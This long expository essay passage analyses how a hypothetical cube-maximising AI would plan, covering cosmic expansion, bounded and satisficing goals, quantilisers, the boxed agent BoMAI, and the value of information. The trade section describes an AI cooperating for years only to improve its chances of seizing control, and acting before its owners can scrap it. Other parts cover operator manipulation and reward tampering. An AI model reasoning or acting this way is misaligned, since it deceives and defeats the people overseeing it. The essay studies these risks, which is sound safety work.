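Light leaving the Earth now cannot reach every galaxy we see, because the space in between is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent now could eventually reach anything currently within 16.5 billion light years. This region, called the reachable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. *A Map of the Universe* gives a similar limit and puts the number of stars at around 2 × 10^21. Armstrong and Sandberg's totals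 are smaller, partly because they count only bright galaxies.

Not all of this is useful for making cubes. According to Ord, 98% of the matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may be impossible to collect. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that expansion at 99% of light speed would still bring about 2.7 × 10^47 kg of planets and other condensed matter within reach. That is about 45 billion trillion times the mass of the Earth, and the stars hold about 700 times as much.

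The reachable universe shrinks as the machine waits. Its radius, measured on a scale that factors out the expansion of space, falls by about one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is roughly

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. In absolute terms this is about three galaxies a year. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02% of the total, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would be left. These figures assume that the dark energy driving the expansion keeps a constant density, and Ord warns that a substantially different cosmology would need a new analysis.

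Three galaxies a year sounds like a reason to hurry. For a maximiser, though, the comparison is with what a year of preparation could add. If *p* is the probability that the expansion succeeds, *f* is the probes' speed as a fraction of light speed and *V* is the volume that light could still reach, then

expected cubes ∝ *p* × *f*³ × *V*

Suppose more testing would raise *p* from 90% to 91%. That increases the expected number of cubes by about 1.1%, enough to justify a delay of around 55 million years. Raising the speed from 50% to 51% of light speed increases it by about 6%, which is worth roughly 300 million years. (The cube rule assumes that the probes keep up their speed. A probe that simply coasts slows down relative to the galaxies it passes, and Ord notes that this can cut its range by as much as half.)

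The machine also loses little raw material by letting the stars burn in the meantime, because less than 0.1% of their mass ever leaves as starlight.

The machine loses little by preparing carefully only if it is safe while it prepares. If it has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of being destroyed, its expected loss from that risk is 500,000 times its loss from the shrinking of the reachable universe. A rival with its own probes could cause just as large a loss. The timetable therefore depends much more on nearby dangers than on cosmology. A sensible machine would spread out locally as soon as it could, so that no single accident could destroy it, and take its time over decisions that it couldn't reverse, such as the final design of the probes.

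### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and his co-authors describe a reason to wait much longer. Erasing one bit of information uses at least

E = *k*_B × T × ln 2

of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. This is Landauer's principle. The radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and as the universe expands it will cool to about 10^(−30) degrees in some 1.4 trillion years. A joule saved until then would pay for about 10^30 times as many erasures. A civilisation that wanted to do as much computing as possible should therefore gather its materials and then sleep. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and suggest it as an explanation for why we see no aliens.

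Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the physics doesn't support sleeping until the universe cools. Erasing a bit means moving disorder somewhere else, and the original argument assumes that the disorder has to go into the background radiation. But the present universe is full of hot and cold objects that can absorb it instead. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can erase bits until the two reach the same temperature, and the number of bits it can erase doesn't depend on the temperature of the background radiation. A civilisation has a reason to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all such temperature differences.

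Until then, the cooling sky gives the AI an extra reason to expand. Even cold, inert matter becomes useful, because a civilisation can build a large box from it, trap some of the background radiation inside and use that radiation as another place to put disorder. Bennett and colleagues add that their argument applies beyond computing, including to a civilisation that wants to arrange matter in particular patterns and loses some energy to friction in the process, which is a fair description of making cubes.

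They caution that their model leaves out some of the physics of an expanding universe, so the question of when to spend energy may still be open. This matters less than it might seem for the cube maximiser, because both papers have the civilisation taking control of matter early and disagree only about when to use it. The enormous gain from waiting would also be in calculation, not cubes, since a colder universe contains no more titanium. At most, the machine might claim its galaxies promptly and delay some of the manufacturing.

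### Trade while the machine is weak

So far, this describes a machine that can already take what it wants. A new one, running on computers that people own and power, might do better by buying its titanium. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two writers who expect such cooperation to last. Mark Waser has argued that intelligent systems must become ethical because collaboration and trade help with almost any goal. J. Storrs Hall appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce.

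In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades as long as it gains more by trading than by using force. They think Waser's argument is reasonable for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity. The principle of comparative advantage does little to extend the argument to more powerful machines, because it compares trading with not trading and doesn't consider taking resources by force. A machine that could use the land under a factory better than the factory's owners do would gain more by taking the land than by trading with them.

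Because the utility function is linear, the titanium that a weak machine could buy is worth almost nothing compared with the reachable universe, so the machine would trade mainly to improve its chances of seizing control later. Suppose that an attempt today has a 2% chance of success. If the machine cooperates for ten years, it runs a 10% risk that someone shuts it down, but an attempt after that would succeed half the time. Waiting gives it a 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% chance, so it cooperates, and for those ten years it might behave just like Waser's ethical machine. If it learned that its owners planned to scrap it next month, the 2% chance would be the best one left, so it would try to seize control before then.

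## What changes when the goal has a limit

The cube maximiser expands because its utility is linear, so every additional cube adds utility. Limiting the goal might not stop this expansion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that an AI whose final goal is to make exactly one million paperclips would go on using resources after the millionth, because it could never be certain that it had succeeded. It might have miscounted, or one of its sensors might be faulty.

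Researchers at MIRI make the same point with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. In *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky gives the broom a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The goal concerns one cauldron and its utility has a maximum, but Soares (2017) points out in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* that a broom with spare resources will use them even when it is 99.9% sure of success. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might require water slightly above the brim. The broom also has a reason to make more brooms, in case something happens to the first.

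### What the last tenth of a per cent is worth

Suppose the paperclip AI has finished its work and is 99.9% sure that the warehouse holds exactly one million. Success scores 1 and failure scores 0. With made-up figures, its options look like this:

| What the AI does next | Remaining chance of failure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Recounts with a different kind of scanner | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 |
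| Also guards the warehouse | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99999 |
| Also builds a spare machine to replace lost paperclips | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999999 |

Each precaution adds a tenth as much to the chance of success as the one before. A person would soon stop because they have other things to do. But the AI has no other goal, so even a gain of 0.000009 justifies taking any amount of steel, provided that taking it doesn't itself make failure more likely.

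That condition makes the limited AI much more cautious than the cube maximiser, which accepted a 60% chance of shutdown for a 10% chance of a mountain range. The paperclip AI already expects a utility of 0.999 and can never get more than 1. Even if seizing control of the Earth would cut the remaining risk to one in a million, it would try only if the chance of ruining everything was below about one in 1,000. The limit therefore gives people some protection, unless they plan to melt down the paperclips, but only until the AI is strong enough to take over with little risk of failure.

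The designers could subtract a little utility for each kilogram of material or joule of energy the AI uses. Yudkowsky considers a broader penalty, for every change the AI makes to the world compared with doing nothing. An AI that cured cancer under this rule might make sure that the patients died anyway, to keep the death statistics the same. The rule also fails for chaotic systems such as the weather, where any action eventually moves the air molecules somewhere else. Once penalised for that disturbance, the AI could rearrange the atmosphere as it liked. Penalising only the use of material and energy avoids these results, but leaves the AI free to do harm that takes little of either.

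### Settling for good enough

Bostrom also suggested an agent that satisfices, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first option that is good enough. A satisficer that needed only a 99.9% probability of reaching a million paperclips would accept the warehouse as it stands, without recounting the paperclips or posting guards. A maximiser whose utility function levels off at a million paperclips would still try to raise that probability.

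A satisficer has no reason to do more than enough, but also no reason to avoid doing more, a flaw Bostrom acknowledges. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine telling one to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible. That plan meets the goal, so the satisficer stops searching.

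A satisficer might also build a maximiser. "Write a program that makes as many cubes as it can" is a short plan, and a good programmer could find it more easily than a detailed schedule for a factory. Sometimes a satisficer would have to create a maximiser to reach its threshold. Suppose it needs an expected 90 cubes, and a supplier tosses a coin to decide what it can get. It gets 70 cubes on tails, while on heads the supplier offers 100, then 120 if it refuses. After heads, the satisficer would take the 100 because that is enough, so its expected total is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 100 = 85. If it rewrote itself as a maximiser before the toss, it would hold out for the 120, raising the expected total to 95, which is above the threshold.

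This example doesn't show that satisficers generally want to become maximisers. The machine could also meet the threshold by binding itself to refuse the first offer, and a machine that chose a complete strategy at the start would need no rewriting. Its choice depends on the order in which it considers plans, which the threshold doesn't determine. If it considers ordinary factory schedules first, it will probably adopt one of them.

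*aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs*, a forum post introducing a research project, starts from a stricter rule, under which the agent makes the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. Overshooting counts as an error, so the rule excludes a plan to make as many paperclips as possible if the agent expects that plan to yield more than the target. The rule needs something more to exclude wild gambles, because if the target is a million paperclips, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion has the required expected value.

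Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a more general reason to doubt that mild goals remove the pressure to survive. In their example, Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and a maximiser stays alive under four of them. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 survives half the time under the four assignments where death is worth at least 5, and always survives under the other two. On average it survives two times in three, the same as the maximiser.

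Their theorem covers any decision procedure that is "retargetable", which roughly means that swapping the utilities around can redirect its choices towards the larger set of outcomes. The result is broad but weaker than the title suggests. An agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random also tends to seek power by the same definition. The theorem counts how many goals favour staying alive, which doesn't measure how hard a satisficer would fight to do so.

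### Deadlines and impatience

A deadline limits the goal in time instead of quantity. If the machine's utility is the number of cubes that exist at midnight on the last day of this year, other stars are useless to it, because even light takes more than four years to reach the nearest one. The machine would also leave Mercury mostly intact, because Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling it takes 31 years. A deadline should also end the recounting, because nothing the machine does after midnight can change how many cubes existed at midnight.

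However, the machine may not be certain that midnight has passed. If it assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to its clock being fast and has no other goal, that chance is enough to keep it making and guarding cubes. The designers could outweigh this chance by giving the machine a small bonus for switching itself off. They would then need a good definition of "off" because, as Soares notes of a similar proposal, a machine might suspend itself while a program it had written continued the work.

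A deadline also gives the machine a reason to hurry. The machine in the previous section had a 2% chance of seizing control now and a 45% chance if it first cooperated for ten years. If its deadline were five years away, cooperating for ten years would take too long. It might settle for whatever it could buy by then, but if the extra cubes from seizing control were worth the risk, it would act sooner and with less care.

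Discounting works more gradually. At a rate of 1% a year, other galaxies are no longer worth pursuing, but the nearby stars still are. If the machine's probes spread outwards at a steady speed, the matter they reach each year grows with the square of the time, which outpaces the discount for about 200 years. Mercury loses only 27% of its value in the 31 years it takes to dismantle. The machine would have to discount the future by about 73% a year to prefer 1,000 tonnes of cubes today to Mercury in 31 years.

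A discount rate that high causes the same problem as a short deadline. With the earlier figures, waiting ten years is worthwhile only if the value of success falls by less than about 27% a year. Above that rate, a machine set on seizing control would take its 2% chance at once. Very impatient machines would take less in the end but be more dangerous in the meantime. People could still be better off, since an attempt with a 2% chance of success usually fails and gives them a warning.

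### Choosing at random from the better plans

Satisficing doesn't specify which adequate plan the agent will choose, and the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to specify it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with a maximiser whose goal is to win money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Taylor's quantiliser instead starts from a base distribution, which is a list of possible actions with a probability for each. The list could come from records of what people do when given the same job. The quantiliser ranks the actions by utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability, and picks one of those at random.

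Suppose that people asked to make cubes choose among three plans with the probabilities in the third column:

| Plan | Cubes | People (*q* = 100%) | *q* = 10% | *q* = 1% | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an ordinary shift | 100 | 95% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Rearrange the furnaces first | 150 | 4.999% | 49.99% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Seize the next town's metal | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |

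If the base distribution gives an action *a* the probability D(*a*), the quantiliser chooses it with a probability of at most

D(*a*) / *q*

A 1% quantiliser is therefore at most 100 times as likely as a person to seize the metal, however many cubes that would produce. Turner and Tadepalli also consider quantilisers, but rearranging the utilities cannot raise any action's probability above this limit.

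By the same reasoning, if people's actions cause an average harm of *k* that the designers forgot to mention, a quantiliser's actions cause an average of at most *k*/*q*. Suppose a seizure does the designers as much harm as losing 100,000 cubes, and they place no value on cubes made from stolen metal. The average result is then worth about 101 cubes to them if the machine imitates people, 115 at *q* = 10% and 50 at *q* = 1%. The maximiser leaves them 100,000 cubes worse off. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why quantilising gets the most utility for any cap on how much likelier an action may become.

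*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that quantilization's guarantee holds if what the designers left out can only make an action worse than its score, or better by no more than a fixed amount. If actions can be far better or far worse than their scores, only plain imitation of people has a guarantee.

Carey also tried quantilisers on three simple control tasks, each with a misleading score. One task rewarded a simulated one-legged hopper for leaning forwards, and the maximiser made it lean until it fell over. Another was a pinball game in which the maximiser could trap the ball between two bumpers. Quantilisers trained on human play beat the maximisers by the true measure in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopper, at *q* = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. In theory, quantilisers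 should have done best in pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The experiments therefore support quantilising over maximising, but only weakly support it over imitation.

The main difficulty is finding a suitable base distribution. Taylor and colleagues say that a random action must be likely to solve the problem if drawn from the top 1% and safe if drawn from the whole list. That may be possible for running a furnace. But if people's plans would succeed at a much harder job only once in a billion tries, *q* must be about one in a billion, and the cap then allows a disaster to be up to a billion times more likely than under the base distribution. The designers must also apply *q* to whole plans, because a machine that picks separately from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make some sequences ten billion times more likely.

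*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to make its successors quantilisers too. The cap offers some defence, because building a successor is itself an action. If people would write an unrestricted maximiser once in a million tries, a 1% quantiliser will do so at most once in 10,000. But programmers often write software that maximises something, so a base distribution drawn from their behaviour might make such a successor quite likely.

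### Finding the right setting

In the worked example, the best value of *q* lies somewhere between imitation and maximisation, and recent theory suggests that this pattern is common. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses agents that maximise a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an astronomical amount of information about their wishes. If its capabilities are sufficiently constrained, however, an agent with a poor proxy can still improve on the present state of affairs. The paper calls this result "Goldilocks' Law".

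Proving that a safe setting exists does not show how to find it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to work against the designers' intentions, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit based on principle. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the paper's argument is right, increasing optimisation until something goes wrong is a poor method for any machine whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

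Developers already limit optimisation when they train language models on a learned measure of human approval. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, reports that aggressive training on such a measure lowers true quality once the model is allowed to drift far from its starting point. Developers measure this drift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages, on a log scale, how much likelier the model's outputs have become. A 1% quantiliser has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from its base distribution. But limiting drift to 4.6 protects much less than the quantiliser's cap does. Training within that limit could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to about 38%, whereas the quantiliser could raise it only to 0.01%. The review also warns that optimising less doesn't fix an unreliable measure. If the software often mistakes bricks for cubes, even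 a very mild optimiser will deliver bricks.

### An agent that stops caring when the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that maximises reward as hard as it can, but is limited in how much it can gain. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.

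Suppose the operator asks for a better furnace design. BoMAI could try to persuade the operator to seize a steelworks, but the operator could do so only after the door had opened, when the episode's rewards would already be final. Power outside the room is therefore useless to BoMAI. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence, and the reasoning seems sound for an agent that understands its situation correctly.

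BoMAI has to learn its situation from experience, though, and it might wrongly conclude that its reward is the number in the computer's memory instead of the number the operator typed. Both theories fit the evidence equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. If BoMAI believed the first theory, it would have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later altered the memory.

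To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues penalise theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ cells of memory gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so each extra cell lowers the weight, much as each extra bit of program does in AIXI. A theory in which events outside the room affect the current rewards has to model the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory. Assuming it does, they prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

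The word "eventually" weakens the safety guarantee, because an agent could do irreversible harm before the guarantee takes effect. Cohen and colleagues reply only informally that they expect BoMAI to learn very early that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to plan anything elaborate there. The agent also needs far more computing power than any real computer has. Their evidence for the memory assumption is also slight. They cite a public leaderboard for simple test environments, where, among the better programs, those built for larger environments used more memory.

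Inside the room, BoMAI still has an incentive to manipulate the operator. It gains from a convincing furnace design whether or not the furnace works, and it might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it the maximum reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. That works if the operator recognises the danger, but doing nothing also means abandoning the furnace. Anyone who wants to use the design must judge whether it is safe before taking it out of the room and building it.

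## How much prediction is worth its cost

An operator who takes a furnace design from a boxed AI has to decide how long to check it before building. The cube maximiser likewise has to decide how long to study before it launches its probes. More study would make success more likely, but each year of it has a drawback. The answer is clear when study has no drawback, so that case is a good place to start.

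### When looking is free

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing. The philosophers Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, summarise this as advice to look before you leap if looking is free.

Suppose the machine must commit to one of two probe designs. The fast probe does better if the dust between galaxies is thin, and the shielded probe does better if it is thick. With made-up utilities:

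| Design | Thin dust (probability 60%) | Thick dust (probability 40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast probe | 100 | 10 | 64 |
| Shielded probe | 70 | 60 | 66 |

If the machine has to choose now, it picks the shielded probe, which has an expected utility of 66. A free survey that was always right would let it choose the better probe for the dust conditions, raising expected utility to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84, so the survey is worth 18. A survey that is right 80% of the time still raises expected utility to 76.4. One that is right only 52% of the time is worth nothing, because the machine would choose the shielded probe whatever the result.

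The value can't fall below zero, since the machine is free to ignore what it finds. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof, which rests on one inequality. Write f(*j*, *k*) for the utility of act *j*, weighted by probability, in the cases where the observation has result *k*. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(*j*, *k*)

The agent picks the best act for each result on the left, and a single act for all results on the right. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that can choose a different tax regime for each American state does at least as well as one that must impose a single regime, because it can still choose the same one everywhere.

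Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. Good treated looking through one's own records as an observation, so the theorem covers evidence the agent already holds. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for an agent that acts over many steps, in which using more of its observations never lowers the value it expects from choosing its next action well.

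### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about expected results, so it doesn't guarantee a better result in any particular case. The 80% accurate survey is wrong one time in five, and the machine then builds the wrong probe.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists further conditions. The facts the agent is unsure about must not depend on what it does, its later choices must fit its earlier plans, and its probabilities must be well behaved. The result can also fail when other agents are involved. The paper credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing that other people's responses to information gathering can leave everyone worse off. For example, a telescope array large enough to survey the dust might reveal the machine's location to a distant rival.

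The theorem also requires that the observation not change the facts being observed. It doesn't apply if the machine drills into an asteroid to find out whether it will hold together and the drilling splits it.

The agent has to learn properly from what it sees, though it need not become certain of anything. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's argument to evidence that only shifts the agent's confidence, such as a glimpse in poor light. But Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which looking does harm. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, they learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so they become two-thirds confident that the number is even, although it is odd. If the number is even, they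 become two-thirds confident that it is odd. Suppose they can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or on even that returns $1 if it wins. Before looking they would refuse both bets, and after looking they would buy the one that loses.

The example depends on people not knowing exactly what evidence they received. Anyone who knew that their evidence was "52, 53 or 54" could work out that the hand was at 53. A machine that stores each sensor reading as a number can check what it received, so it seems less exposed to this problem than a person, unless its beliefs come from a trained network that it can't inspect.

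Finally, the agent must maximise expected utility, and many people don't. They prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that pays $1 million in the first and nothing in the second, whichever option is taken. If people learned beforehand that the draw fell outside that 89%, the two choices would become identical, and in one of them they would become willing to take the option they now reject. They therefore have a reason to avoid learning where the draw fell before they choose.

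In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". It may well be false as a claim about every possible agent and situation. But a cube maximiser that keeps exact records and surveys some dust without attracting attention seems to meet the theorem's conditions easily, except the one about cost.

### A price for each year

Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that information is almost never literally free. According to the received view, as Wheeler describes it in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, apparent exceptions to Good's theorem hide a cost of learning, and once that cost is explicit, the agent weighs it against the better choice that learning allows.

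For the cube maximiser, the obvious cost is delay. The following model is only an illustration, with invented learning curves. Let p(*t*) be the probability that expansion succeeds after *t* years of study, and let λ be the share of the reachable universe that slips away each year. The machine picks the *t* that maximises

p(*t*) × (1 − λ*t*)

At the best stopping time, one more year would add exactly as much as it loses:

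p′(*t*) / p(*t*) = λ / (1 − λ*t*)

Here p′(*t*) is the rate at which study raises the probability of success. The left side is the proportional gain from another year of study, and the right side is the proportional loss.

Ord's figure for the yearly loss puts λ at two in ten billion, so the machine loses 0.02% of the total by studying for a million years. If the study raises the probability of success from 90% to 90.1%, it is worthwhile, since 0.901 × 0.9998 is about 0.9008, which is more than 0.9. The machine would break even if the study raised the probability to about 90.02%.

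How long it should go on depends on how quickly it learns. Suppose the probability of failure starts at 10%:

| Effect of study on the probability of failure | Best time to stop | Probability of failure left | Share of the universe lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 1,000 years | 18,400 years | 0.00003% | 0.0004% |
| Halves every million years | 8.4 million years | 0.03% | 0.17% |
| Drops to a half after 1,000 years, a third after 2,000, a quarter after 3,000, and so on | 706,000 years | 0.014% | 0.014% |

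The slowest of these learners studies longest because after 18,400 years it still has nearly everything left to learn, while the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain.

All three figures assume that nothing threatens the machine while it studies. A yearly risk of destruction has much the same effect as a larger λ. If the risk is one in 100,000, the fast learner should stop after about 2,800 years instead of 18,400. If the risk is one in 10,000, the machine should launch at once, because even its first year of study would add less than it risked.

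### Studying while expanding

So far the machine has sat still while it thinks. A sensible one would go on digging up Mercury at the same time, so study would take energy and material instead of holding everything up. If it gives a share *s* of its resources to study and builds with the rest, its expected output is proportional to

p(*s*) × (1 − *s*)

Diverting 1% of all resources to prediction is just worthwhile if it raises the probability of success from 90% to 91%, because 0.91 × 0.99 = 0.9009, which is slightly more than 0.90. An increase to only 90.5% would not be enough.

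That rule suits a machine that already owns all the matter it will ever have. A machine that has only reached Mercury can justify far more prediction. If it spent half its energy on study, dismantling the planet would take 62 years instead of 31, and the delay would lose it about six billionths of the reachable universe. It could even turn all of Mercury into computers. The planet is roughly a trillionth of a trillionth of the planets and other condensed matter within reach, and the machine could still make the computers into cubes when it had finished with them.

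Some decisions can't wait for the results, however, because a probe on its way to another galaxy is hard to call back. Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing "look before you leap" with the principle that an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so without a drawback, even if it never learns the answer. They give the example of programming a computer to place one bet or another according to what a coin is made of. In the same way, the machine could launch a probe that measures the dust it meets and adjusts its shielding, though the sensors and spare shielding would add weight.

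The machine could also send corrections after the probes. Ignoring the expansion of space, a radio message sent one year after launch would take one year to reach a probe travelling at half the speed of light, and 99 years to reach one travelling at 99% of light speed, which would still have most of its journey to go. But a probe that accepts new instructions in flight will also accept them from anyone who can imitate the sender, so the machine might prefer to finish the design before launch.

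### What counts as too much

The slow learner in the table gains more from eight million years of preparation than from any shorter period, so even a very long preparation is not necessarily excessive. An agent devotes too much effort to prediction by its own standards if it keeps studying when, given its probabilities and utilities, acting sooner or using fewer resources for study would have higher expected utility.

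The value of a survey depends on what the AI could expect beforehand, so a survey that turns out to change nothing may still have been worth making. By the same test, the paperclip AI that keeps recounting its million paperclips isn't wasting steel, because it has no better use for it.

An ideal expected-utility maximiser can't over-invest if one policy is better than all the others, because it would choose that policy. Over-investment can occur only if there is no best policy or if a limited machine fails to find the best one.

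### Long shots

The cube maximiser's utility has no ceiling, which makes it sensitive to tiny chances of enormous gains. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the usual story, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a huge reward in return, using powers you can't rule out. If you refuse, the stranger names a larger reward. Some promise will eventually be large enough to make handing over the wallet look like the better choice, unless your utility has a maximum or your doubts grow as fast as the promises.

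The cube maximiser could get into this position even without a stranger. If each cube weighs a gram, the stars and planets within reach would make about 10^53 of them. Suppose the machine gives a probability of 10^(−40) to some undiscovered physics that would allow 10^100 cubes, and that a long enough search would find it if it exists. The expected yield of the search is 10^60 cubes, about ten million times as many as the machine could make without it. The machine would turn every star it could reach into laboratories, and would almost certainly find nothing. If it later ruled that theory out, it could move on to a less likely one with a larger payoff.

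The search is not over-investment by the definition above, because it has the higher expected utility. But the machine runs into a problem when it tries to add up the expected utility of all the unlikely hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis number *n* has a probability of 1/2^*n* and would yield 3^*n* cubes if true. Each hypothesis then contributes 1.5 times as much expected utility as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

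*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) shows that, for a broad class of agents, no choice of prior can make the probabilities shrink faster than the promises grow. These agents give every computable environment some probability, as AIXI does, and those probabilities have a computable lower bound. Their utility depends on what they perceive and is unbounded, in the sense that a program can find experiences worth more than any given number.

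The proof uses a function B(*n*), which is the largest number that any of the first *n* programs on a list will print before stopping. Short programs can print very large numbers, and B exceeds any computable function infinitely often. For each *n*, one can describe an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far, then runs the program that prints B(*n*) and gives the agent experiences with a utility of at least B(*n*). The lower bound on the environments' probabilities shrinks at a computable rate, so infinitely many environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, and the sum is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, the sum is always undefined.

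More evidence doesn't help, because the environments in the proof match whatever evidence the agent has. Good's theorem doesn't help either, because it compares expected utilities, and here the expected utilities of launching today, studying for a million years and never launching are all infinite or undefined. This leaves the agent with no usable standard for judging whether it has put too much effort into prediction.

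The theorem doesn't strictly cover the cube maximiser, whose utility depends on cubes in the world and not on what it perceives. But the construction looks easy to adapt by replacing the environment that delivers valuable experiences with a short program that simulates an enormous space and fills it with B(*n*) cubes.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this result, each of which drops one of the theorem's assumptions. One is to define utility over something other than perceptions, but whether expected utility then exists depends on the function. Another is to use an uncomputable utility function, which can work, though no machine could calculate it. A third is to use a smaller set of hypotheses, which could exclude the troublesome environments but might also exclude the true one. The hypothetical AIXI-atomic came to believe it was attached to a giant computer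 because its hypotheses excluded the true environment.

The simplest option is a bounded utility function, one that never rises above some maximum. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that the expected utilities of a computable utility function over perceptions converge if and only if the function is bounded.

A bounded version of the cube goal might be

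U = *N* / (*N* + *K*)

where *N* is the number of cubes and *K* is a constant that the designers choose. Utility climbs towards 1 but never reaches it. With *K* = 10^53, the certain supply of 10^53 cubes is worth 0.5, and the search for new physics adds less than 10^(−40). The machine makes its cubes.

The designers have to choose *K* carefully. If they set it at 10^100, the certain supply is worth only 10^(−47), while the search is worth half of 10^(−40), so the laboratories are again the better option. Roughly, when *K* is much larger than *N*, a chance of a payoff far beyond *K* is worth more than a certain *N* cubes if its probability is greater than *N*/*K*. A high ceiling therefore still allows some very unlikely payoffs to outweigh a certain supply.

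A low ceiling creates a different problem. A machine with 99 times *K* cubes has a utility of 0.99, and doubling its stock would add less than 0.005. It would give up a vast number of possible cubes to avoid a 1% risk to the ones it has, and it would have the same reasons as the paperclip AI to keep counting and guarding them. Nothing about cubes determines where the ceiling should be, so the designers would be replacing the original goal with another one, partly to make the calculation workable.

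### Ignoring very small probabilities

Most people deal with the mugger differently, by treating a sufficiently tiny chance as zero. A designer could make the machine do the same by having it count any probability below, say, one in a billion as zero. At most a billion mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a probability of one in a billion or more, so the expected utility becomes a finite sum. The rule would also stop the paperclip AI from recounting once the remaining chance of error fell below the threshold.

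The rule's results depend on how the machine divides up the possibilities. Every sequence of 40 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a trillion. A machine that applied the rule to complete sequences would discard all of them and have no expectations left about the coin. It has to group the sequences, for example by the number of heads, and a different grouping can lead to a different decision.

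Small risks also add up. If the machine ignores a one-in-ten-billion chance of disaster every year for ten billion years, it has ignored a cumulative risk of about 63%. It could avoid this by applying the rule to its whole plan instead of to each year, but then it must decide where a plan begins and ends.

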